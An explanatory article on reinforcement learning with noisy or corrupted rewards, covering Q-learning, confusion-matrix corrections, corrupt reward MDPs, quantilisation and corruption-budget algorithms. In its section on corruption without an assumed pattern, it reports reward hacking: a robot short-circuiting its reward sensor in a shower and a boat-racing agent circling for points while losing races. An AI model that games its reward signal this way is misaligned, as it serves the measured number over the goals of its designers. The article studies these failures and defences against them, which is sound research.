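# Learning from noisy or uncertain rewards in sequential decision problems: the methods, their assumptions and their limits with several agents

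## Rewards, noise and why sequences make noise harder

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent receives the reward as a number after each action, and most of the theory assumes this number is correct. In practice it may come from a sensor, a human rater or another program, all of which make mistakes. The *true reward* defines the task and is the standard by which people judge a policy. The *observed reward* is what the agent receives. When the two differ, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour even if it learns efficiently.

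How much harm faulty rewards do depends on whether actions affect more than the next reward. Researchers have studied faulty rewards at length in bandit problems, where an agent picks repeatedly from the same options and no pick affects the next one. Maity and Mitra (2026) point out in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* that much less is known about problems in which an action also changes the situation the agent faces next.

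### The Markov decision process and Q-learning

The standard model of sequential decision problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents, whose rewards and next states depend on what all of them do.

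A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The Q-function does the same accounting for a state and an action together, and the best achievable Q-function, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation

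$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the mean reward. An agent that knows $Q^*$ acts optimally by taking the action with the highest entry.

Suppose an agent stands in a room with a door. Leaving earns +1 and ends the episode. Waiting earns −1 and keeps the agent in the room. With $\gamma=0.9$, leaving has a Q-value of 1, and waiting once before leaving has a Q-value of $-1+0.9\times 1=-0.1$, so the agent should leave at once.

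Q-learning finds these numbers without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance. The agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after each step it moves the relevant entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a fresh estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and every table entry starts at zero. The agent waits, receives −1, and the entry for waiting drops to −0.5. It then leaves, receives +1, and the entry for leaving rises to 0.5. In the next episode it waits again. The new estimate for waiting is $-1+0.9\times 0.5=-0.55$, which moves the entry to −0.525. This estimate includes the agent's earlier estimate for leaving. Building one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it is one way a faulty reward spreads.

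### Three kinds of reward uncertainty

The phrase "reward uncertainty" covers three different situations, and a method made for one of them may be useless in another.

The reward itself may be random. A working slot machine, for example, pays out on some pulls and not on others. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) allows for this by giving the agent a probabilistic reward whose mean depends only on the state and the action. Only the mean matters when choosing a policy by its expected total reward.

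A definite reward may also reach the agent through a faulty channel. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give the examples of robot sensors that respond to temperature and lighting, human instructors who disagree widely, and adversaries who tamper with the signal. They describe the channel by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of observing each reward level for each true level. With two levels, the matrix reduces to two flip rates: $e_+$, the probability that the high level appears as the low one, and $e_-$, the probability that the low level appears as the high one.

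The reward function may also be incompletely specified. The designer of a delivery robot, for example, may not have decided how many minutes of delay are acceptable to avoid scratching a wall. Even if the channel is flawless and the agent receives exactly the number the designer programmed, that number can be wrong. More samples do not help, because the missing information is about the designer's aims and is not in the data.

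Random rewards and errors in the channel that reports them are distinct in theory, but sometimes impossible to tell apart from data. Suppose that when an agent waits, it observes a reward of +1 on 60% of tries and −1 on the rest. This could be a lottery with a mean of 0.2, or a fixed reward of −1 that a sensor misreads as +1 60% of the time. The agent sees the same numbers in both cases, but the value of waiting is quite different. Wang and colleagues make the general point, so they estimate the confusion matrix only in problems where the true reward for each state and action is deterministic.

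### Bias, variance and what Q-learning already tolerates

The variance of an estimate measures how far it scatters from sample to sample. Its bias is the difference between its average and the true value. Zero-mean noise adds variance to the observed reward but no bias. Biased noise shifts the average, and taking more samples does not remove the shift.

Suppose two faulty sensors measure the waiting reward, whose true value is −1. The first adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The standard error of its average reading is 0.1 after 400 waits and 0.01 after 40,000. The second sensor reports +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Its average settles faster because its readings vary less, but it settles at 0.2, which is 1.2 too high.

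Rare errors can also cause bias. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, construct an MDP in which one action truly earns $d$ and the other $-d$, and an attacker replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the readings with extreme values of the opposite sign. With $d=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, false readings of −299 for the first action and +299 for the second change their mean observed rewards from +1 and −1 to −2 and +2, which reverses their ranking.

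Ordinary Q-learning already copes with zero-mean noise, in the limit of endless data. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates used for each entry satisfy

$$\sum_n \alpha_n=\infty,\qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2<\infty$$

The first sum lets an entry move any distance from a bad starting value, and the second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the effect of noise to vanish. A learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit meets both conditions and would make each entry a plain average if the estimates for later states stayed fixed. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, reached the same conclusion with bounded variance in place of bounded rewards. Their proof relies on each sampled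 cost being an unbiased estimate of its mean (they minimise costs, which is the same problem with the sign reversed). Independent zero-mean noise with bounded variance does not change the mean, so the observed reward meets the same conditions as a random true reward and the table still converges to $Q^*$. The noise must average to zero for each state and action separately, because errors that cancel only across the whole environment still distort individual entries.

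The same reasoning shows what happens under biased noise. Maity and Mitra (2024) prove that if a fixed share of rewards comes from some other fixed distribution, Q-learning still converges as reliably as before, but to the optimal Q-function of a different MDP. This MDP has the same states and transitions, but its rewards are the mean observed rewards instead of the true ones.

This convergence is guaranteed only in the limit. In finite-time analyses, the error after $T$ updates shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes about four times the data. Many of these results also assume more than finite variance. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes the usual assumption as rewards that are either deterministic or "light-tailed", meaning that extreme values are very rare.

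Zero-mean noise by itself also creates a temporary bias. The Q-learning update takes the maximum over noisy value estimates, which tends to select one that is too high. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) equates this effect with the "winner's curse" in economics and attributes very slow learning in noisy problems to it. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports that, in a small test environment with Gaussian noise, overestimation was greater when the noise had a larger standard deviation and smaller when the actions differed clearly in value.

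### Correcting noise in a single decision

The methods for biased rewards start from a simpler problem, supervised classification with wrong labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, consider examples with labels $+1$ or $-1$, drawn independently, where chance flips each label with a probability that depends only on its class. They assume that the two flip rates, $\rho_{+1}$ and $\rho_{-1}$, are known and sum to less than 1. A loss $\ell(t,y)$ measures how badly a prediction $t$ fits a label $y$, and they replace it with

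$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}$$

whose average over the flips equals the loss on the correct label. Say both flip rates are 0.2, a right prediction costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. The corrected loss is then $-1/3$ when the prediction agrees with the observed label and $4/3$ when it disagrees. A prediction that is truly right agrees 80% of the time and averages 0, and one that is truly wrong averages 1, as both should. The price is variance: the corrected numbers spread wider than the originals, and the spread grows without limit as the flip rates approach a sum of 1. On one synthetic dataset the methods in the paper kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted. All of this relies on independent examples, and a classifier's prediction on one example has no influence on which example comes next.

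### What a sequence adds

Suppose the agent in the room with the door now has at most 20 steps, and rewards are not discounted. The true reward for waiting is still −1, but the agent sees +1 with probability 0.6. It always sees the correct reward for leaving. The flip rates are therefore $e_-=0.6$ and $e_+=0$.

If the agent has a single choice to make, the noise is harmless. The mean observed rewards are 1 for leaving and 0.2 for waiting, so the agent leaves, and it would do so for any misreading probability below 1. Over 20 steps the totals come out differently:

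| Plan | Mean observed total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | 1 |
| Wait 19 times, then leave | 4.8 | −18 |
| Wait all 20 steps | 4 | −20 |

The plan that looks best to the agent loses it 19 points of true reward. No amount of experience corrects this, because the plan does bring an observed reward of 4.8.

With these flip rates, a true reward $r$ has a mean observed value of $0.4r+0.6$. The factor 0.4 shrinks the differences between rewards without changing their order. The 0.6 is a bonus added on every step, whatever the agent does. It cancels when the agent compares options in a single choice or plans of equal length, because each receives the same total bonus. In the room, however, the agent controls the number of steps, and by waiting it collects the bonus 20 times. Equal lengths would not prevent the problem if the flip rates varied from state to state, because the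 agent could then favour the states where errors raise the observed reward most.

With no step limit, waiting looks better than leaving whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8, so only heavy discounting prevents the agent's mistake. At $\gamma=0.9$, waiting forever has an observed value of $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$, compared with 1 for leaving, but its true value is −10.

Errors also spread to the value estimates of earlier states. For example, the agent might start in a corridor outside the room, where it can either take a sure +1.5 and finish or enter the room for no immediate reward. Every reward in the corridor is accurate, but Q-learning calculates the value of entering from its estimate for the room, which is 2 instead of 1. It therefore values entering at $0.9\times 2=1.8$ instead of 0.9, and the agent enters the room rather than taking the 1.5. Maity and Mitra (2026) explain that corruption biases both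 the current reward and the bootstrapped estimate, and that the bias can accumulate unless the algorithm controls it.

The accumulated error is bounded. According to a theorem in *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy human preferences, if the reward error averages at most $\delta$ over the states and actions a policy visits, the error in that policy's Q-values averages at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting forever reaches this bound exactly. The reward error is 1.2, and the gap between the observed value of 2 and the true value of −10 is $12=1.2/0.1$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the gap would be 120. Jaakkola and colleagues explain that summing several observed rewards before using an estimate reduces the dependence on wrong estimates but increases variance. This doesn't remove the error here because the summed rewards are themselves biased.

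When noisy rewards lead the agent to a worse policy, they also change which data it collects. Suppose the agent follows its table 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random. Once it prefers waiting, it leaves on only 5% of its steps, and the other 95% of its readings come from the faulty sensor. In *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that when a method estimates the confusion matrix during learning, an error in that estimate can lead to unexpected states and actions, after which errors in the reward estimates build up.

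For tabular Q-learning, this should matter less than the other two effects in the long run, because an agent that keeps trying every action in every state converges to the same values whichever data it sees most. It matters more when data are limited or exploration stops. Even zero-mean noise can then cause lasting errors, because after a few unlucky readings the agent may stop taking a good action and so get no new readings to correct the mistake.

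## Corrupted rewards with no assumed pattern

The faulty sensor in the room with the door had a fixed error rate, so anyone who knew the rate could correct for it, but many faults have no such rate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The paper also cites a real agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy but lost every race. As with other biased noise, more samples do not remove the error, and an agent that seeks high observed reward is drawn to the places where the errors occur.

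### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt and colleagues model these faults with a corrupt reward MDP. This is an MDP with a finite number of states, true rewards $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and one extra component, a corruption function $f$. In state $s$ the agent observes

$$\hat R(s)=f_s(R(s))$$

Each state has its own $f_s$, which can be any function from rewards to rewards. In the shower, $f_s$ turns every true reward into 1, and in a state with a working sensor, it leaves the reward unchanged. Both $R$ and $f$ stay fixed over time. The agent knows neither, but it always knows which state it is in.

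A policy's regret after $t$ steps is how much less true reward it has earned than the best policy for the same world. The agent does not know which world it is in, so the paper uses worst-case regret, the policy's largest regret in any world the assumptions allow.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the assumptions allow every true reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

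$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi')$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the worst-case regret after $t$ steps. The cleverest possible policy is at most twice as good as the worst one.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true rewards are $1-R(s)$ and the corruption function is $f_s(1-x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes $f_s(R(s))$ in both worlds and behaves identically in both. If it earns a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy can earn in the first world. The regret there is $M-G$. The best policy in the mirror world earns $t-m$, so the regret there is $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. Since $M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy, choosing the first world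 to maximise $M-m$ gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in both the shower and the kitchen. In one possible world, the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, and in the other these values are reversed. If the robot spends 70 of its 100 steps in the kitchen and the rest in the shower, it loses 30 units of reward in the first world and 70 in the second. Splitting its time equally gives a worst-case loss of 50, the lowest possible.

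Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that no agent can outperform a random one, which is slightly stronger than what they prove. If nine of the robot's ten actions lead to the shower, choosing actions at random loses 90 in the worst case. The theorem does show that some assumption about the corruption is necessary. It does not apply to surrogate rewards, which assume a random noise process, or to worst-case planning, which assumes a known set of reward functions.

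### Why compensating for corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next assume that corruption is limited. The designers guarantee correct rewards in certain safe states, such as the laboratory where they built the robot, and at most $q$ of the other states, called "risky", are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that every observed reward is close to the true one, but all their examples violate this.

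They also make the environment easy. The agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state indefinitely. High rewards are common. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Few practical problems let an agent stay in any state it chooses, but a failure is more telling when conditions are this favourable.

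Two idealised agents face this environment. The "RL agent" maximises expected observed reward, as tabular Q-learning does in the limit. The "CR agent" starts with a probability for every possible world, updates these probabilities from what it observes, and maximises expected true reward. It uses observed rewards only as evidence about which world it is in.

Both agents can fail almost completely. If two or more states may be corrupt, then for some sets of worlds that meet all the assumptions, each agent's worst-case regret approaches $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

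The RL agent fails because it goes to the highest reading, which may be false. The CR agent fails because different worlds can produce the same readings. Suppose five risky states have observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the agent settles in the fifth after visiting them all. In a second world with the same readings, the true reward is 0.2 in the fifth state and 1 in the first. The assumptions allow this world because only two of its states are corrupt and it has plenty of high rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it stays in the fifth state and earns 0.8 less than it could on every step. If it preferred another state, a similar construction would make that state the bad one. The argument holds only if the agent's starting probabilities make it strictly prefer one state to all others, which Everitt and colleagues show is true of almost all priors.

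The theorem is a worst-case result. A CR agent still does well on average if it has good reason to think the second world unlikely. But that reason would have to come from something other than the rewards, because the agent can learn a state's reward only in that state, so it can't check an exaggerated reward against observations from other states.

### Cross-checking from other states

The first remedy is to give the agent a second source of information about a state's reward. In Everitt and colleagues' decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s$ receives a reward reading for a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may be a different state. Some pairs of $s$ and $s'$ give no reading. Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives the reading. The short-circuited robot may get false readings about every room while it is in the shower, but in the kitchen it can ask a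 person about the reward for showering.

The limit on corruption carries over: readings received in safe states are correct, and at most $q$ of the other states give false ones. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state $s'$, at least one of two conditions holds:

- it can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state
- it can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ different states

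The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt and the agent has readings from five, at least three readings are correct and agree. Fewer readings can be enough if they agree. For example, if at most one state is corrupt, two matching readings from different states must be correct, because a false value would require both states to be corrupt.

Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary learning problem, and the paper proves that the CR agent's average regret per step falls to zero. The result gives little idea of how quickly this happens. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every reading, and the bound on the expected time is $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states. In a five-by-five grid with five actions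 and $D=8$, the bound is about $8\times10^{16}$ steps. A real agent would surely need far fewer, but the paper does not estimate how many.

Whether the conditions hold depends on the source of the readings. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only when there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the agent receives them back in the laboratory, and stories about human life can meet the second, since a story can describe almost any state and the agent can hear it almost anywhere. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a human's actions, is a borderline case because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, the human's choices affect what happens in only one of two states, and the agent always misperceives them there. It wrongly concludes that the human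 wants to stay, and nothing it sees in the other state corrects the mistake.

The vote also works only if the errors depend on the agent's location. If an evaluator misjudges showering in the same way wherever the robot is when it asks, the readings will all agree on the wrong reward.

### Quantilisation

The second remedy needs no extra data. A quantilising agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. It accepts a slightly lower observed reward so that it can choose from a larger set of states, most of which should have uncorrupted rewards.

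Suppose at most one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and the high-reward assumption holds for all of them. With $\delta=0.968$, the assumption guarantees about 32 states with a reward of at least 0.968. Even if the corrupt state is among the candidates and has a true reward of 0, the agent picks it about 3.2% of the time. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least about $0.968\times0.968\approx0.94$, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

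In general, a higher threshold raises the reward of a sound pick but leaves fewer candidates, so a corrupt state becomes a likelier choice. The best compromise for $q$ corrupt states is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the average regret per step is then at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

The protection weakens quickly. If 4% of the states may be corrupt the bound is 0.36, and at 25% it is 0.75.

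How an agent randomises affects how often it ends up in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem in which one action leads to a sound state with a true reward slightly below 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one almost always ends up in the corrupt state, because that state has the higher observed reward and most actions lead to it. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, regardless of how many actions lead to each, and so ends up in the sound one half the time.

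The bound assumes the agent can stay in any state it chooses. For other environments, the paper defines a version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy. With 25 states and five actions, there are about $3\times10^{17}$ such policies, not counting randomised ones. The guarantee also weakens when the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

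The experiments use a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step. The softmax agent is a Q-learner that picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

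| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward averaged about 0.92 in all three settings because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did far better on average, but their results varied widely from run to run because an agent that randomly picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

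The agent's definition does not explain the results for one goal tile. Every threshold in the table excludes the empty tiles and includes the goal and corrupt tiles, so all three agents should choose from the same set. Choosing uniformly at random from that set would give an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these values, but those for one goal are lower and fall steeply as $\delta$ rises. The grid also breaks the assumption that high rewards are common, so the theoretical bound does not cover these experiments.

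Quantilisation treats every high reading as equally suspect, whereas *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tries to identify the suspect ones. The method gives a reward less weight when several value estimates or human annotators disagree about it, and Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of agents exploiting false rewards. It assumes that reward errors are large only where there is disagreement. The shower breaks this assumption because its sensor shows 1 every time, which produces no disagreement among the estimates.

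### A budget spread over episodes

Another line of work limits how often corruption happens instead of where. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that plays many episodes of $H$ steps each. Most episodes follow one fixed MDP, but in $B$ episodes an adversary may change the rewards and transition probabilities in any way. The adversary knows the agent's policy for the coming episode before deciding whether to interfere, and the agent never learns which episodes were corrupted or how many.

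Some loss is unavoidable because the adversary can place the reward on whichever action the agent is least likely to take. By doing this at every step, it can make the agent lose on the order of $H$ per corrupt episode, or $BH$ in total. The aim is to keep the corruption from adding much more loss by misleading the agent in later episodes. Standard algorithms are vulnerable because they explore mainly at the start, when a burst of false data can make them abandon a good action permanently.

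Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log T$ learners in parallel, where $T$ is the total number of steps. Learner $\ell$ receives the data from roughly one episode in $2^\ell$. If 100 episodes are corrupt, learner 7 receives fewer than one of them on average, so it can account for the corruption by slightly widening its confidence intervals. It learns slowly because it has little data, but it can rule out clearly bad actions. Each learner passes its remaining actions to the next, which has more data but less protection from corruption. In a bandit problem this would be nearly enough. In an MDP, the faster learners may visit states that the more protected ones never reach, so the algorithm sometimes switches to a more protected learner partway through an episode.

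The regret of this algorithm grows roughly as $B\sqrt{T}+B^2$, so each corrupt episode also increases the regret from learning in the clean ones. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the multiplication of $B$ and $\sqrt{T}$, but its algorithm is too slow to run in practice. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then reached $\sqrt{T}+B$ with an efficient algorithm. It runs several learners that each assume a different budget and uses their results to choose among these assumptions. Their $B$ adds up the size of the changes in each episode, so a slight change uses less of the budget than a drastic one.

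The next table compares the three over $T = 10^6$ episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1. It omits constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Algorithm | Growth of regret | $B=100$ | $B=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $(1+B)\sqrt{T}+B^2$ | 111,000 | no guarantee |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms* | $\sqrt{T}+B^2$ | 11,000 | no guarantee |
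| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}+B$ | 1,100 | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues measure regret in true reward, and their rate matches a known lower bound. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour still described it as the best rate in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026). Ye, He and colleagues proved the same rate for an agent that learns a model of corrupted transitions, in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024). In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), a budget limits how many human preference labels an adversary may flip. The agent knows an upper limit on that number but cannot ask for the same label twice.

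Some recent bounds look better than $\sqrt{T}+B$. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves a bound of $U+\sqrt{UB}$ when the transition probabilities are known. $U$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, and is small when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves a bound of the same form, with a larger $U$, when the agent has to learn the transitions.

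Both papers measure regret in the observed losses (a loss is a reward with its sign reversed), including those the adversary has altered, so a robot that stands in the shower has no regret by this measure. In any episode, the observed and true values of a policy differ by at most that episode's share of the budget. Regret compares two policies, so measuring it in true losses instead can increase it by as much as $2B$. With $U=1{,}000$ and $B=10{,}000$, the bound on observed regret is about 4,200, but the bound on true regret is about 24,200. The bounds on true regret are therefore still linear in $B$, and their advantage is that $U$ replaces $\sqrt{T}$.

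### Why persistent corruption defeats a budget

The shower gives a false reading in every episode, so every episode is corrupt and $B$ grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A bound of $\sqrt{T}+B$ then allows the agent to lose a fixed amount in every episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues make the same point about budgets for transitions, where a large change at a single state is enough to make regret grow linearly.

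A better algorithm cannot solve this. If the agent observes a reward of 1 in the shower in every episode, it gets the same data as in a world where showering really is worth 1 and no reward is corrupt. Any algorithm that learns well from clean data must learn to stand in the shower in that world, so it must do the same in the corrupt one. Budget methods work because the clean episodes eventually outweigh the corrupt ones, but here the agent never observes the shower's true reward.

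Schlisselberg and colleagues avoid the linear penalty for transitions by assuming that an adversary controls the transitions only at a few fixed steps of each episode. Their regret grows exponentially with the number of these steps, but it does not depend on how extreme the changes are. Their approach does not help with false rewards, because they too treat the observed losses as the real ones.

In the corrupt reward MDP, by contrast, the shower is a single corrupt state, however many episodes it affects. Cross-checking can expose it if the robot can learn about the shower from elsewhere, and quantilisation will usually avoid it if there are enough other good states. A fault that disturbs every sensor for only one day uses little of a corruption budget, but it violates this model's assumption that most states always give correct readings.

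## Flipped rewards corrected with a confusion matrix

Random sensor errors that occur at fixed rates are easier to deal with than the error in the shower example, because the readings still carry information about the true reward. Wang and colleagues use the error rates to replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, corrected so that its mean equals the true reward. The learning algorithm stays the same.

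### The confusion matrix

Suppose the true reward always takes one of $M$ levels, $R_0,\dots,R_{M-1}$. The confusion matrix $C$ has one row for each true level and one column for each observed level:

$$c_{j,k}=P(\text{observed reward}=R_k \mid \text{true reward}=R_j)$$

Each row of the confusion matrix adds up to 1. A perfect sensor's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the basic model the same matrix applies in every state, so the chance of an error depends only on the true reward level.

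With two levels, and the low one first, the matrix contains only the two flip rates. The version on the right is for the room with the door, where waiting truly earns −1 but appears as +1 with probability 0.6:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1-e_- & e_-\\ e_+ & 1-e_+\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_{\text{room}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of the two-level matrix is $1-e_+-e_-$, which is 1 for a perfect sensor and 0.4 in the room. If it is 0, both rows are the same, so the agent sees the same mix of readings for either true level and no correction can recover the difference. This happens in the shower, where both rows put all their probability on the maximum reward. Readings can still be corrected when the determinant is negative. For example, a sensor that always shows the wrong level has a determinant of −1, and someone who knows this can reverse every reading.

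### Deriving the surrogate reward

Let $\hat r_+$ and $\hat r_-$ be the numbers the agent will use when it observes the high level $r_+$ and the low level $r_-$. Their average should equal the true reward in both cases:

$$(1-e_+)\,\hat r_+ + e_+\,\hat r_- = r_+$$
$$e_-\,\hat r_+ + (1-e_-)\,\hat r_- = r_-$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

$$\hat r_+=\frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+-e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-},\qquad \hat r_-=\frac{(1-e_+)\,r_--e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

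This is the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, with rewards in place of losses. Researchers have since used the same correction to train language models.

In the room, $\hat r_+=(0.4\times1-0)/0.4=1$ and $\hat r_-=(-1-0.6)/0.4=-4$. The agent therefore keeps each +1 it observes and turns each −1 into −4. Leaving always shows +1, so its mean is still 1. Waiting now averages $0.6\times1+0.4\times(-4)=-1$, its true reward. The correction has to be as large as −4 because the agent cannot tell a false +1 from a real one, so it can offset the false ones only through the −1s it observes. Waiting 19 times and then leaving now has a mean total of −18, and the agent's best plan is to leave at once.

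With more levels there is one equation for each, and together they read $C\hat R=R$, where $R$ lists the reward levels and $\hat R$ the surrogates. If $C$ has an inverse, the solution is

$$\hat R=C^{-1}R$$

Extra levels also make the noise more dangerous. With two levels and flip rates that add up to less than 1, errors never reverse a single choice. Three levels are enough to break this. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2, and the sensor reports the first two correctly but shows a true 2 as 0 with probability 0.6:

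$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0.6&0&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat R=C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

An action that truly earns 2 has a mean observed reward of 0.8, so an agent making a single choice would prefer an action that earns 1. The correction replaces each observed 2 with 5. Since the better action's reward is observed as 2 with probability 0.4, its corrected mean is $0.4\times5=2$, and the agent chooses correctly.

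### Convergence and its price

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-function for the true rewards. They assume a finite MDP, a known and invertible confusion matrix $C$, and the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge.

The proof tracks the gap between each table entry and its correct value in $Q^*$. When the agent updates an entry, the mean of the surrogate reward cancels the true reward inside $Q^*$, leaving only the error in the next state's estimate, multiplied by $\gamma$. On average, the target of each update is therefore off by at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table. The surrogates are bounded, so their variance is finite, and the table converges to $Q^*$ by the theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues. Wang and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since the correction turns biased noise into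 zero-mean noise, which Q-learning already tolerates.

The price is more variance. For true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they prove

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\;\le\;\frac{M^2}{\det(C)^2}\,R_{\max}^2$$

The upper bound comes from the formula for an inverse matrix, which divides by the determinant. In the room, the observed reward for waiting has a variance of 0.96 and the surrogate has a variance of 6, which is $1/0.4^2=6.25$ times as much. To estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.1, the agent needs 96 waits with the observed reward and 600 with the surrogate, but the mean of the observed reward differs from the true mean. The upper bound is loose here. If the rewards are shifted to 0 and 2, which leaves the variance unchanged, the bound is 100.

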